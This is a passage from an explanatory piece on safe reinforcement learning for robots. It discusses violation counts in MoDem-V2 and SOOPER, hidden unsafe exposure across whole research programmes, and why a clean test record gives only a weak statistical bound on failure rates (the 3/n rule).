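Starting from ten demonstrations per task, MoDem-V2 clearly outperformed a policy copied from them on the real robot after at most about two hours of further data. At 12.5 decisions per second, two hours is 90,000 steps, less than a hundredth of a standard 10-million-step run. Lancaster and colleagues report that the robot learned safely with "minimal human intervention", which is encouraging but doesn't mean it had no faults.

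The detailed violation counts for MoDem-V2 come from simulation, where a violation meant exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. MoDem's violations rose sharply once it began to explore, while MoDem-V2 generally had far fewer. Each of MoDem-V2's changes also reduced violations when added to MoDem alone, except in the bin task. In that task, sampling near the copied policy or using several networks increased violations, although the full method did much better. Penalising high torque also did not reduce violations enough.

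More recently, Wendl and colleagues kept SOOPER's physical race car within its cost limit in five runs. These runs give a more complete safety record than a final test would because they cover all of training, but their energy-weighted cost isn't comparable with a count of faults.

### Exposure that papers leave out

Most papers report exposure for one training run of the finished method. The research behind that run usually involves much more exposure, including from pre-training recordings, demonstrations, failed settings, comparison methods and repeated runs with different random seeds.

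One of SOOPER's prior policies was learned from two million recorded transitions. If 2.5% of those transitions were unsafe, the recordings contain 50,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate for a whole study. They ran five algorithms three times on each task, with 10 million steps per run for the two simpler robots and 100 million for Doggo:

| Robots | Tasks | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps |
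|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point and car | 12 | 180 | 10 million | 1.8 billion |
| Doggo | 6 | 90 | 100 million | 9 billion |

If the average run had just met the limit, the study would have included about 270 million unsafe steps. A single run with one of the simpler robots would have had 250,000, or about a thousandth as many. The true total was probably higher, because two of the algorithms ignored the limit and CPO usually exceeded it. The estimate also leaves out the runs the researchers used to tune each type of algorithm by hand.

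The cost rates published with SPOWL support a similar conclusion without an assumed rate. Running each method once on each of the seven tasks gives a total cost of about 8.9 million, of which SPOWL accounts for only 0.7 million.

All of this happened in simulation and harmed nobody. The same research programme would be unacceptable on physical machines, which helps explain why MoDem's full comparison took place in a simulator. A company that has to retune the method for every new machine would repeat part of this unsafe exposure each time.

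### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability p of a violation in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean episodes, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in a thousand. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs three million clean episodes. A single violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 episodes to claim a rate below one in a thousand.

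Most robot experiments are much smaller. The filter that used a thermal camera to keep wax from overheating succeeded in all 20 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. (For small n, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n.) If SOOPER's five runs with the race car count as independent trials, they are compatible with a 45% chance that another run would exceed the limit.

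The episodes also have to resemble the conditions the robot will work in. Three thousand safe trips across a dry landing don't show that the robot is safe on a wet one. If a robot makes 100 trips in each of 30 buildings and the danger depends almost entirely on the building, the record is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. The upper limit on the risk in a new building is then about 10%.

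If the policy keeps learning during the test and changes after every episode, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the average risk of all the policies that produced the record. The latest policy may be riskier than that average, for example because it has begun to forget a hazard. To bound its risk, researchers would have to freeze it and start counting again.

Selective reporting can make a clean record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. If ten designs each have a true violation rate of one in 1,000 episodes, and researchers test each for 1,000 episodes, about four will finish without a violation. A paper that describes only one of those four would report a clean record for a design that is no safer than the other nine.

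Under this rule, the car company in the earlier example, which can accept one crash per 100 million miles, would need to drive about 300 million miles without a crash. Strictly, those miles count only for the version of the software that drove them, so an update that changes how the car drives would restart the count.
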